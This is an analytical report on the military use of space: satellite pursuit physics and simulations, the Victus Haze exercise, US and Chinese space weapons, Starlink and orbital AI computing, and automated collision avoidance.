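A pursuing satellite gains on its target faster the lower it drops. On each lap it gains about 3π times the difference in their average heights, so a satellite 10 km lower gains about 94 km. At an altitude of roughly 630 km, a lap takes 97 minutes, so that satellite would close a gap of 1,000 km in about 17 hours. Engineers measure a spacecraft's fuel by how much it can change the craft's speed. Dropping 10 km uses about 5.4 metres per second (m/s), and climbing back uses the same again.

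| Average height below the target | Time to close 1,000 km | Fuel needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 34 hours | 5 m/s |
| 10 km | 17 hours | 11 m/s |
| 20 km | 9 hours | 22 m/s |

Halving the chase time doubles the fuel needed. Changing the tilt of an orbit takes far more fuel. If the planes of the two orbits differ by one degree, matching them takes a velocity change of about 130 m/s, twelve times as much as the 17-hour chase. A satellite that has matched its target's plane, the warning sign that Clayton Swope looks for, has already made the maneuver that needs the most fuel. From 100 km behind, it could reach the target in one lap with a velocity change of about 11 m/s.

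Over the last few kilometres the chaser has to rely mainly on its own sensors, because tracking from the ground is too imprecise and too often interrupted. To ram the target, it only has to be in the same place at the same time, but to seize it with a robotic arm, it also has to match the target's speed.

All this assumes that the target stays on its path. If the target fires its engine, a person or a computer has to make a new plan for the chaser.

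### Pursuit as a game

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied such chases as mathematical games in which one player tries to reach another that is trying to escape. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many simulated chases and gradually favours the moves that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several versions. Yang and colleagues plan the long approach by conventional calculation and use a learned program only for the close-range chase. They tested it from many starting positions and against several escape strategies. Other groups have trained programs to cope with a delay between decision and action, or to direct one swarm of spacecraft against another. The pursuit tests the survey describes are simulations.

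It is easy to show that a sophisticated program beats a simple one in a single scenario, especially if the target hardly resists. In *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026) asked when a more sophisticated program makes any difference. They built a simulator at Stanford University that can run thousands of chases at once, and varied the fuel, thrust, sensors and starting distances.

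In the basic chase, the pursuer starts 300 m from the evader and has 30 minutes to come within 10 m, with enough fuel to change its speed by 5 m/s. Some of the programs follow simple rules that react to where the target is now. Others are planners, which simulate many possible sequences of engine burns before each move and favour those that turn out best. None of the programs learned from experience, so the results apply to planning software, not machine learning.

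Fuel determined the outcome of most chases. Against an evader that just fled at full power, switching the pursuer from the best simple rule to the best planner changed its chance of success by at least ten percentage points in only 9 of 90 combinations of fuel and thrust.

A chase in a straight line through empty space shows why fuel matters. Suppose the pursuer starts 300 m behind the evader at the same speed, and both can accelerate at 0.01 m/s². The pursuer has enough fuel to gain 5 m/s, and the evader has enough to gain 3.75 m/s. The gap stays at 300 m while both engines burn, but the evader runs out of fuel after 375 seconds. The pursuer burns for another 125 seconds, ends up 1.25 m/s faster, and comes within 10 m about 11 minutes after the start. If both had the same amount of fuel, the gap would never close.

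The simulation includes the curving motion of real orbits. With these amounts of fuel, the best pursuer caught the fleeing craft 84% of the time. Giving both sides four times as much fuel cut this to 27%, because the evader could keep running for 25 of the 30 minutes, leaving the pursuer little time to use its advantage. With a fifth of the original fuel on both sides, the pursuer succeeded only 1% of the time.

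Those figures assume that each craft always knows exactly where the other is. When Eddy and colleagues gave the craft imperfect sensors, so that the pursuer misjudged the evader's position by an average of 3.5 m, the planner's success rate fell from 84% to 5%, while one of the simple rules stayed at about 30%. A government in a hurry could easily choose the planner, because tests with perfect information are the easiest to run and the planner does best in them.

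Seizing a fleeing satellite is harder than hitting it. When a capture required the two craft's velocities to be within 0.5 m/s of each other, no pursuer with the same thrust as its target and a third more fuel caught more than 9% of the evaders. A robotic arm is therefore a greater threat to a satellite that cannot flee or whose owners have not noticed the approach.

Software mattered much more in a second game, in which a guard satellite protects another satellite from an attacker. The attacker starts 1,000 m from the protected satellite and the guard 200 m from it. With equal fuel and thrust, and against an attacker that also used a planner, the results were:

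| Guard | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% |
| Best simple rule | 1% |
| Best planner | 83% |

Against a less sophisticated attacker, the simple rules missed by 35 to 40 m, and unlimited fuel did not help. The planner that did better predicted where the attacker was going instead of chasing it.

This gives countries a defensive reason to want better pursuit software. But the guard wins by coming within 10 m of a moving spacecraft, and an attacker needs to do the same. A rival that saw such a guard parked beside an American early-warning satellite could not tell whether it would stay there. This is another case of the problem Robert Jervis described, in which offensive and defensive forces look alike.

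Eddy and colleagues hope that open research like this will make fighting less likely. They cite a result from bargaining theory that two sides who are fully informed about each other should settle rather than fight if conflict is costly. But so much depends on fuel, and governments rarely publish how much their military satellites have left. The simulations also cover only one spacecraft against another, over distances of a few kilometres at most, and do not test what happens when a satellite must save fuel for the next encounter.

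### Victus Haze

In 2026 the US Space Force staged this kind of chase in orbit, in an exercise called Victus Haze. It hired two companies, True Anomaly and Rocket Lab, to pursue and photograph each other's spacecraft. True Anomaly's Jackal launched on a SpaceX rocket on 3 May, and Rocket Lab launched its own craft, Puma, from New Zealand on 19 June.

The launch of Puma was itself a test of speed. Rocket Lab had to reach alert status, which took less than 48 hours, and then be ready to launch on 24 hours' notice into an orbit it had not known in advance, according to Space Systems Command's *US Space Force demonstrates responsive launch for VICTUS HAZE mission* (2026). Colonel Bryon McClain, who also oversees the interceptor programme, said the aim was to show that the United States could respond to "irresponsible behavior on orbit". The partners included the Space Force laboratory that has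 been developing AI tools for satellite tracking.

The first encounters were limited to inspection. By 1 July, Jackal had found Puma, flown around it and photographed it. A week later, Rocket Lab reported that Puma had tracked, approached and photographed its own target in under 59 hours, 25 hours ahead of the deadline.

The more interesting chase followed an order that the Space Force gave True Anomaly on 14 July. True Anomaly reports in its *VICTUS HAZE Mission Update* (2026) that its team made and checked a plan in under 30 minutes. Jackal then fired its engines several times over 23 minutes to close in, but Puma moved away during the approach. Jackal sent its data to the ground, the team made and checked a new plan, and Jackal carried it out and photographed Puma.

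| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| First plan | People on the ground, using the company's software |
| Estimating Puma's path from Jackal's sensors | Software |
| Keeping track of Puma during the chase | Software |
| Deciding how to respond when Puma fled | People on the ground, using the company's software |
| Burning the engine | The spacecraft, following the team's plans |

The automation was therefore real but limited. True Anomaly also writes that its tracking algorithm "performed flawlessly", but it published no error rates. Its claim to be the first company to pursue an evading target in space covers only missions of this type. It does not say how close Jackal came or how long the second plan took. These omissions matter because the company builds autonomous spacecraft and has a commercial interest in the results.

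Its argument for more autonomy is that whoever can observe, decide and act faster will control the encounter, and that operators who worked by hand for hours would lose the target. The July chase supports this, but it also suggests that people with good planning software can keep up, at least while they are in contact with the spacecraft. The case for letting the spacecraft choose its own burns is stronger when it is out of contact. Most of the simulated chases at Stanford ended within half an hour, and a satellite in low orbit may wait longer than that for its next ground station.

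Breaking Defense's *Space tag* (2026) gives a more independent account of the exercise. The Space Force set objectives and limits but no script, and neither company knew exactly how the other's craft would behave. Brian Rogers of Rocket Lab said earlier exercises had targeted a dead satellite or a cooperative companion, and he compared those exercises to kindergarten. The two companies planned to keep swapping roles for about six months, with shorter deadlines and harder targets.

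This is a sensible way to find out what works. Both spacecraft belong to companies that agreed to take part, so an error would cost money and might create debris, but nobody would mistake it for an attack by a foreign power. The test provides much better evidence than a simulation with perfect sensors, though one successful chase isn't enough to estimate how often later ones would succeed.

Victus Haze is officially for surveillance, but the office that manages it is responsible for space combat. Both companies are also working on interceptors for Golden Dome. The Space Force has asked for $86 million for the wider programme in 2027, part of the $300 million it wants through 2031, and plans at least three more demonstrations. Executives at both companies were reluctant to tell Breaking Defense what the later manoeuvres would involve.

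### "Dogfighting" and the spaceplane

In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the second most senior officer in the Space Force, said China was "practicing dogfighting" in space. Dogfighting normally means close combat between fighter planes. He was referring to five Chinese spacecraft that had manoeuvred near one another in low orbit.

Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, calls such language incorrect and often inflammatory. Raju argues that there were no warring parties, because all five spacecraft belonged to China, and no evidence that they were preparing for combat. The lack of evidence is the stronger objection, since common ownership does not rule out training for war. Air forces practise dogfights against their own planes. But satellites that service or inspect one another also have to fly close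 together, so the movements alone do not show which purpose China had.

The same standard should apply to Victus Haze. Its spacecraft are all on the American side, and their official task is to take photographs. But one of them was trying to escape, and True Anomaly wrote in its own headline that Jackal "hunts" Puma. If Chinese officials had published that headline about two of their own satellites, American officials would probably have treated it as proof of hostile intent.

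China's uncrewed spaceplane is harder to interpret because so little is known about it. In June 2026 it released a small satellite, which looped around another Chinese satellite and then headed back towards the spaceplane. This account comes from the tracking company LeoLabs, as reported in *US, China arm for space warfare* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times. China's state news agency describes the spaceplane as an experimental craft for the peaceful use of space. The United States has a similar, equally secretive spaceplane, which the Space Force says is carrying out tests and experiments.

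Reuters also examined Chinese patents, procurement notices and academic papers. It found that researchers with military links were working on satellites that could pursue and capture other spacecraft, and on ways to make their fuel last longer during a pursuit. Patents and papers show interest but don't prove that a working weapon exists, and American researchers publish on pursuit too. Still, the attention to fuel makes sense, because fuel often decided the simulated chases. It also gives American officers a reason to worry about China's refuelling experiments, even if China intends only to refuel satellites, since a satellite that can refuel can keep chasing for longer.

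Reports of unexplained approaches to foreign satellites are a more direct cause for concern than exercises among a country's own satellites. Eddy and colleagues cite more than six cases between January 2024 and March 2025 in which Chinese or Russian satellites came close to those of other nations without warning or explanation. Raju notes reports that China, Russia and the United States have all been making such approaches more often. International law does not explicitly require them to give notice or keep their distance, though several governments and researchers have proposed rules that would.

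### The operation near Shiyan 12-01

In September 2025, American operators in Colorado steered a US military satellite close to a British military communications satellite. The two governments announced the operation, and the Royal Air Force said it was meant to check that the British satellite was working properly. Neither government mentioned that a Chinese satellite, Shiyan 12-01, was passing about 83 km below. Reuters learned this from the tracking company Slingshot Aerospace.

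Three space experts with military backgrounds told Reuters that the operation looked like a message to China. One of them, the retired British air force officer Andrew Turner, thought it was "almost certainly" meant to show allied unity and warn China not to interfere with the British satellite. Neither government commented on how close the Chinese satellite had been. General Douglas Schiess, who was involved in the operation and now leads the Space Force, said shortly afterwards that satellites could make such approaches to check on an ally's satellite or find out whether an adversary was "doing something it shouldn't".

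Chinese state media say that Shiyan 12-01 surveys the space environment, while The Straits Times describes it as a suspected spy satellite. The published tracking data fit either spying on the British satellite or only passing it. If it was spying, the Americans may have been responding to a Chinese approach. Otherwise, Chinese officers could have seen an American satellite arrive near theirs for no obvious reason.

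If the two governments wanted to warn China, saying nothing about Shiyan 12-01 let them do so without a public quarrel. But it also made the message easy to misread, because China had to work out what the warning was about, or whether there was one.

### How practice can look like preparation

Each country knows why it is practising and has to infer why its rival is.

| Activity | What its owner says | What a rival could fear |
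|---|---|---|
| Victus Haze | Practice in responding to threats in orbit | Practice in launching an attacking satellite at a day's notice |
| US-British operation | An inspection of an allied satellite | A rehearsal for approaching the Chinese satellite nearby |
| Chinese spaceplane | An experiment for peaceful purposes | A carrier that can release attackers once it is in orbit |
| Chinese refuelling tests | Servicing | A way to keep pursuing satellites in action for years |

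The fears in the right-hand column have some basis, because each activity would help a country that was planning an attack. But each would also help a country that only wanted to protect or maintain its satellites, so it is weak evidence of a country's intentions.

A chaser satellite that starts 1,000 km behind its target needs about 17 hours to reach it if it saves fuel, which gives the target's owners time to watch, call the other government and think. A chaser that starts 100 km behind needs only an hour and a half. A country that expects war may therefore want to place its satellites near its rival's beforehand, and the rival has the same motive. Once both have done so, each could disable important satellites with little warning and would have reason to act first, which is a form of crisis instability.

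A satellite cannot flee every approach, because each escape uses fuel. If it could change its speed by a total of 50 m/s before running out of spare fuel, and each escape and return used 10 m/s of that, five false alarms would leave it with no spare fuel for another escape. A rival could cause such alarms on purpose. The owner therefore has to decide which approaches to take seriously. Software can detect that a satellite has changed course and calculate where it could go, but because attacks are rare, most of its warnings of hostile intent would be false, as with missile warning.

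### The announcement of 14 September 2026

American officials had been preparing the public for weapons in orbit for more than a year. In April 2025 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, which runs military operations in space, called openly for them, saying "We need orbital interceptors" (Defense One, *The US needs ‘weapons in space,’ SPACECOM head says*, 2025). That September Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said the United States had not started the race to weaponize space (Machi, *USAF Secretary*, 2025). An executive order in December emphasised the Space Force's role in attack as well as defence.

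On 14 September 2026, Meink told a conference near Washington that the United States now had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces against hostile action. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive capabilities in space. Meink said afterwards that the phrase was "very well thought out" and refused to elaborate.

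West (2026), in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, notes that Space Force doctrine uses "space control" for both offensive and defensive operations, and for anything from temporary disruption to destruction. In March, Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told Congress that foreign "space control weapons" put American satellites at risk. Six months later, Meink described American space control weapons as a means of defence.

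The next day, Schiess said that the weapons could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) infers from this that, besides protecting American satellites, the weapons might disable foreign satellites that help an enemy find targets on Earth.

The military case for such a weapon is serious. On 27 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an Iranian missile attack on an American base in Saudi Arabia wounded 12 service members and destroyed a radar plane. CNN later reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before the attack. A weapon that could have blinded or jammed those satellites for an hour might have protected the people at the base. But using it would have been an American attack on Russian satellites, in a war that Russia had not openly joined.

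### What the government kept secret

Reporters asked Meink what the weapons could do, how many there were and whether anyone had tested them, but he would not say (Demarest, 2026, *There are American weapons in space*). Officials have not disclosed when the weapons went into orbit, where they are, or whether they are purpose-built weapons or satellites that also do other jobs.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suspects the weapons announced in 2026 are jammers. Jammers would create no debris, and she told Smith (2026, *Meink*) that Russia and China already have them in orbit. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell made a similar guess. If Samson and McDowell are right, the weapons would be less alarming than many people imagined, because a jammed satellite can usually work again once the jamming stops. But jamming an early-warning satellite during a nuclear crisis could be extremely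 dangerous.

The Soviet Union began testing satellites that attacked other satellites in the late 1960s, and the United States used one spacecraft to intercept another in 1986. Now, for the first time, a government has said publicly that it has weapons in orbit and is operating them. No general rule prohibits this, since the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

No public evidence shows what part AI plays in the announced weapons. A jammer might use software to recognise a signal and choose how to block it, and a weapon that approached its target might use the kind of planner tested at Stanford, but both are guesses. In the same speech, Meink promised "large numbers of highly autonomous systems", but he did not connect the remark to the weapons in orbit. He was speaking for both the Air Force and the Space Force, whose future equipment includes drones and aircraft.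 According to the U.S. Space Force, he also said that the threat was changing faster than he had thought possible when he took the job 18 months earlier. That is evidence of pressure to hurry, but it does not show how the Space Force responded.

### Will the weapons deter anyone?

The weapons were announced for deterrence, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. West compares the problem of a secret deterrent to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and does not tell anyone in time. But an enemy that learns exactly how a jammer works may find a way around it, and Meink said that giving details "would actually not benefit deterrence".

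The compromise was to reveal only that the weapons exist. This protects them from countermeasures, but Chinese and Russian planners cannot know which American satellites are armed, so they may start to regard any that comes near one of theirs as a possible weapon. The next inspection of an allied satellite could look more threatening to them than the one in 2025 did.

Doug Loverro, a former senior space official at the Pentagon and NASA, doubts that the announcement had much effect. He told Novelly (2026), in *Space war looms*, that deterrence was "partially the case, but not really true", because China and Russia had long assumed that the United States had weapons in space. If they had, the announcement would have done little to deter or frighten them.

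Samson fears that it will backfire in another way. The United States depends on satellites more than any other country and so has the most to lose if fighting in space becomes normal. She expected China and Russia to use the announcement either as proof that America was the villain or as an excuse for their own offensive programmes. The Soviet defence industry's use of SDI gives her prediction some support. A month later she told Novelly that the United States might be ready to start a war in space, but she did not know if it was ready to finish one.

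China responded in the first of the two ways Samson had predicted, urging the United States to stop its military build-up in space (Baptista, 2026, *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*). Its foreign ministry had already accused Washington of stoking an arms race with Golden Dome and possible weapons in orbit. The complaint is hard to take at face value from a country that has destroyed a satellite with a missile and is developing several other ways to attack satellites. Meink's claim that America did not start the race has the same weakness, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-satellite weapons long before China was.

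American plans seem to go beyond the announcement. In August Whiting had said that the armed forces needed weapons that destroy satellites as well as ones that jam them, and that one of his top priorities for 2029 to 2033 was countering large constellations in low orbit, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Jamming or ramming a few satellites would do little against a constellation of thousands. In the first week of September his command also held its first live exercise in manoeuvring satellites together, in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits, while six allies took part in a parallel exercise.

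*US Air Force confirms space weapons testing amid China’s own acceleration* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in December Meink went further and confirmed that the United States had begun testing weapons in space. He justified the tests by the need for access to "probably one of the largest economic zones there is". Confirming the tests may strengthen deterrence a little, since an enemy has more reason to fear a tested weapon. But Schiess had said in September that the Space Force was already operating weapons in orbit. The public record does not show whether the tests came before that or involved the same weapons.

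## Commercial constellations and AI computing in orbit

Armed forces buy much of their satellite communication and imagery from private companies, so competition between those companies affects the military balance. A company that launches thousands of broadband satellites also gives its home country cheap rockets, a network that is hard to destroy, and experience using software to run a huge fleet. Rival governments want their own networks, and their generals look for ways to disable the first company's network.

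### Starlink and its rivals

SpaceX's Starlink, which sells internet access from low Earth orbit, is far ahead of its competitors. The table uses the 28 November count from *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026), a running tally by the tracking site azmth.

| Network | Owner | Active satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX (United States) | 11,186 |
| OneWeb | Eutelsat (listed under the United Kingdom) | 651 |
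| Amazon Leo | Amazon (United States) | 427 |
| Qianfan | Shanghai Spacecom (China) | 275 |
| Guowang | China SatNet (China) | 249 |
| Rassvet | Bureau 1440 (Russia) | 30 |

Starlink accounts for two-thirds of all active satellites and has 21 times as many as the Chinese networks China SatNet and Qianfan combined. State-owned China SatNet plans about 13,000 satellites, and Qianfan's backers have talked of more than 15,000.

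Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. Three people told Reuters that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered an engineer that autumn to cut coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian ones. Front-line units lost their drones and struggled to coordinate artillery. The sources said Musk feared that a Ukrainian success might provoke a Russian nuclear response (Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). SpaceX did not confirm the account, and Musk has denied ever disabling the terminals. If the sources are right, a businessman made a judgement about nuclear escalation that a government would normally make.

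SpaceX's next intervention was public. In January 2026, Russian troops began fitting smuggled terminals to attack drones on a large scale. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* describes two rules that SpaceX imposed in response. The first disconnected terminals moving faster than about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the drones' cruising speed. The second, which took effect at the start of February, cut off all unregistered terminals in and around Ukraine.

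Russian commentators complained of "a hellish mess", and Ukrainian officials said assaults had stopped in many places. Both had reasons to exaggerate, but outside analysts also found a large effect. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front had become 20 to 40% less effective, and expected Russia to need at least three to five years to find an adequate replacement.

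SpaceX also sells governments a version of its satellites called Starshield, announced in December 2022. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX was building hundreds of spy satellites for the NRO under a $1.8 billion contract. The US government provides about a fifth of the company's revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). SpaceX is also developing interceptors for Golden Dome, and CSIS reports that it has agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. A Chinese planner would find it hard to separate the company's broadband business from its defence work.

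American planners have the same difficulty with China. *The Final Frontier*, a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" erases the line between military and civilian space activities. The commission exists to warn Congress about China, and its language reflects that, but military-civil fusion is official Chinese policy.

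### Why put computers in orbit?

A satellite can often collect more data than it can send home. Suppose an imaging satellite records 1,000 gigabytes a day and its radio sends one gigabit per second. Sending everything would take more than two hours, or 13 or 14 ten-minute passes over a ground station. If a program on board finds the ships in the pictures, the satellite can send only their positions, which takes a fraction of a second and can be done immediately through another satellite. An armed force tracking a moving ship could benefit more from that speed than from a sharper camera.

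An analyst who receives a position without the picture cannot check whether the object is a warship or a ferry. The satellite could store the picture and send it on request, but an officer in a hurry may not ask for it.

China has gone furthest in putting AI computing in orbit. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which they hope to expand to thousands. They said each satellite could perform up to 744 trillion operations a second, and all 12 together about 5,000 trillion. They also said the satellites carried an AI model with eight billion parameters and laser links to share the work. Zhejiang Lab has since reported running AI models on board and linking satellites by laser. By the launch figures, the 12 satellites together have about the computing power of two or three Nvidia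 H100 data-centre chips, which is plenty for sorting images but very little compared with a data centre.

The American company Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Google and the imaging company Planet Labs plan to launch two test satellites carrying Google's AI chips by early 2027.

SpaceX wants to move the computing behind ordinary AI services into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, using a network called Starmind. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, allowed it to launch up to one million satellites for the network, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). SpaceX must begin deploying Starmind by November 2033 and have half of it in orbit five years later, according to Hu (2026), in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*,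 a Chinese business report. Hu adds that operators sometimes ask for more satellites than they intend to launch. The first purpose-built satellite, AI1, is due in late 2027.

The military significance of these projects is mostly inferred from what they could do. The FCC cited growing demand for AI computing as its reason for the approval, and Three-Body's backers present it as a scientific and commercial project. But a model that can find bridges in an image can be trained to find missile launchers, and both governments already use their companies' satellites for defence.

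### Heat, radiation and cost

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but in a vacuum a satellite can only radiate it, according to The Next Web. A surface radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 20 °C, or 293 K, that is about 418 watts per square metre, so getting rid of one megawatt takes about 2,400 square metres of radiating surface.

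An AI1 satellite is supposed to run 120 kilowatts of computing. At 20 °C, it would need about 290 square metres of radiating surface, which a two-sided panel of 145 square metres would provide. Running the panel at 60 °C would reduce its area to about 86 square metres. These figures leave out the heat that the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, so a real panel would have to be larger. The main cooling system of the International Space Station handles about 70 kilowatts. Heat therefore doesn't make the plan impossible, but each satellite would need more cooling capacity than the station's main system has, and SpaceX would have to mass-produce the equipment cheaply.

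Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam and found that the memory began to malfunction only after nearly three times the radiation dose the company expects over five years. The result is encouraging, but a beam test of one chip does not show how reliably thousands would operate for five years. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares, warns that any failed part could mean a permanent loss of capacity. It also states that nobody has ever operated or attempted AI computing in orbit, which appears to conflict with Three-Body and Starcloud unless SpaceX means computing on a much larger scale.

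Google estimates that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram for orbital data centres to compete on running costs. SpaceX charges commercial customers about 21 times that today. It aims to close the gap by making its new Starship rocket fully reusable. In November 2026 SpaceX recovered Starship's upper stage for the first time, but it did not recover the booster from that flight.

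SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. That would take more than 800,000 satellites a year at 120 kilowatts each, though bigger satellites would reduce the number. SpaceX has taken seven years to build its Starlink network of about 11,000 satellites. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) contrasts that warning, from SpaceX's prospectus, with Musk's more confident public statements. But US law requires companies to list such risks, and listing them protects companies from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that SpaceX's engineers expect to fail.

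### How a satellite decides to dodge

Starlink's collision-avoidance system is the best-documented case of software that steers satellites on a large scale. Each operator predicts where its satellites will be and estimates how far off each prediction might be. SpaceX uploads its predictions to a shared database, and a US military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, checks them against other objects' orbits every eight hours. If the chance of a collision is too high, the Starlink satellite plans and performs a small engine burn to avoid it.

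The chance depends on how closely the two objects should pass and how uncertain that distance is. Let R be the distance between their centres at which they would touch, d the predicted miss distance, and σ now the typical error in the prediction. If the error is the same in every direction and much larger than R, the probability of a collision is roughly

P = R²/(2σ²) × e^(−d²/2σ²).

Many operators move a satellite when the collision probability P exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC that it uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million. With R = 10 metres, the two thresholds work out as follows.

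| Typical error in the prediction | Moves at 1 in 10,000 if the predicted miss is under | Moves at 3 in 10 million if the predicted miss is under |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 280 m | 440 m |
| 300 m | 560 m | 1,160 m |
| 1,000 m | never moves | 3,200 m |

In the last row, the prediction is so poor that even a forecast of a direct hit has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right, so a satellite using the common threshold stays where it is. Bad data can therefore make a dangerous pass look safe. The stricter threshold avoids this mistake but makes the satellite dodge objects that would have missed it by kilometres. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details, which leaves it with the larger errors in the lower rows.

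Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, *Space.com* reported a total of more than 355,000 for the year. Starlink had made 144,404 in the same six months a year earlier, but de Selding warned in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had already lowered its threshold for manoeuvring by then. A rising count may therefore reflect greater caution as well as more crowded orbits.

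If a million satellites each manoeuvred to avoid collisions as often as today's do, they would make about 42 million manoeuvres a year, more than one every second and too many for people to approve individually. The decision is also well suited to automation because the rule is clear, an unnecessary manoeuvre wastes only a little fuel, and the operator can check afterwards how close the objects came. The basic form of this automation follows set rules and doesn't use machine learning, but it still gives the satellite considerable autonomy.

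Such software has military consequences beyond its use in interception. When a satellite moves almost every week, foreign observers must sort through many harmless manoeuvres to find a hostile one. An enemy who knows the threshold could also, in principle, steer a satellite past a Starlink craft repeatedly to make the Starlink craft use fuel. Yaogan-36 04C, part of a Chinese series that Western analysts regard as spy satellites, caused 1,057 Starlink manoeuvres in the half-year. That number is no sign of harassment, because a satellite whose orbit crosses Starlink's will meet many Starlink satellites by chance, and a satellite belonging to an Argentine-founded imaging company caused 1,457.

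### When both satellites move

Two automated systems can cancel out each other's avoidance manoeuvres even when each follows its own rule correctly. If two satellites are due to meet at the same height and each climbs 500 metres on the assumption that the other will not move, they will still meet.

In spring 2021, a OneWeb satellite was due to pass close to a Starlink satellite. OneWeb said it could not plan around Starlink's automated system, so SpaceX switched the system off for that satellite and OneWeb moved its own. SpaceX later disputed that the pass had been a near miss.

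SpaceX now has a more systematic method for avoiding collisions with satellites passing through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite well in advance, and SpaceX takes over as the closest approach nears. If the other operator doesn't move its satellite or moves it too little, SpaceX still has time to act. The two operators also don't need to discuss every pass. The method works only with operators that have agreed to it. SpaceX reports that, outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

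China had no such agreement in 2021. That December it told the United Nations that its space station, with astronauts aboard, had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. Before the first manoeuvre, on 1 July, a Starlink satellite had descended from about 555 km to 382 km, near the station's altitude. Before the second, on 21 October, a satellite was manoeuvring continuously and its path was hard to predict, according to China. The United States replied in January 2022 that its military had found no significant risk of collision and would have warned China if it had. Both governments may have been honest, because the Chinese operators could not know what the Starlink software would do next. Their prediction therefore had a large error, and with people aboard they had good reason to move anyway.

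In December 2025 SpaceX made its own complaint. Michael Nicolls, a vice-president at the company, said that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite without any coordination. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that this would have happened nearly 48 hours after its rocket released the satellites, when its job was over. The incident fits a gap that SpaceX describes in its report. Checks on a launch end soon after the satellites separate, but the military may take from a day to several weeks to catalogue them. Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that each country was complaining about the safety of the other's constellations.

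A Chinese satellite caused 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in early 2026, more than any other satellite. SpaceX lists its operator as "GUOX / ZJ Lab", which probably means ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, so it may well be one of the Three-Body computers. An agreement about who moves first would not require either country to give up anything of military value. It would also make a sudden change of course near a crewed station easier to interpret.

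### Bandwidth and pictures

Sharing out a satellite's capacity can require choosing between military and civilian users. Suppose a satellite can carry 100 units of traffic over a town near a front line, but an army headquarters wants 60, a hospital 30 and a stock exchange 50, for a total of 140.

| Rule | Army headquarters | Hospital | Stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone by the same share | 43 | 21 | 36 |
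| Army first, then the hospital | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Highest bidder first (here the exchange), then the army | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Software decides in milliseconds which unit stays connected, using a rule that somebody chose months earlier, perhaps in a sales contract. *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion article in The Space Review, argues that such settings amount to decisions about national power even though they look like configuration. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, but it does not cover this software.

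A Ukrainian soldier told *Politico* that Starlink's block on unregistered terminals, meant to stop Russian use, had also disconnected some Ukrainian military terminals whose owners had not yet registered them. SpaceX updated its list of registered users once a day, so a unit that registered in the morning might be without communications until the next day. The harm came from a crude rule and slow updates, not from AI. A machine-learning system might have identified Russian terminals by their behaviour, but it could also have cut off Ukrainian ones for reasons nobody could explain to the soldiers using them.

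Imagery companies faced a similar choice in 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. In March Planet Labs began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On 4 April the company said it would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked every provider to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The government asked companies to act "voluntarily", according to The Jerusalem Post. Another American company, Vantor, limits requests for pictures of places where US and allied forces are operating, its spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

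The delay was meant to keep Iran from using the pictures to attack American and allied forces, but it also kept the pictures from journalists and aid workers. The software only had to enforce decisions that people had made.

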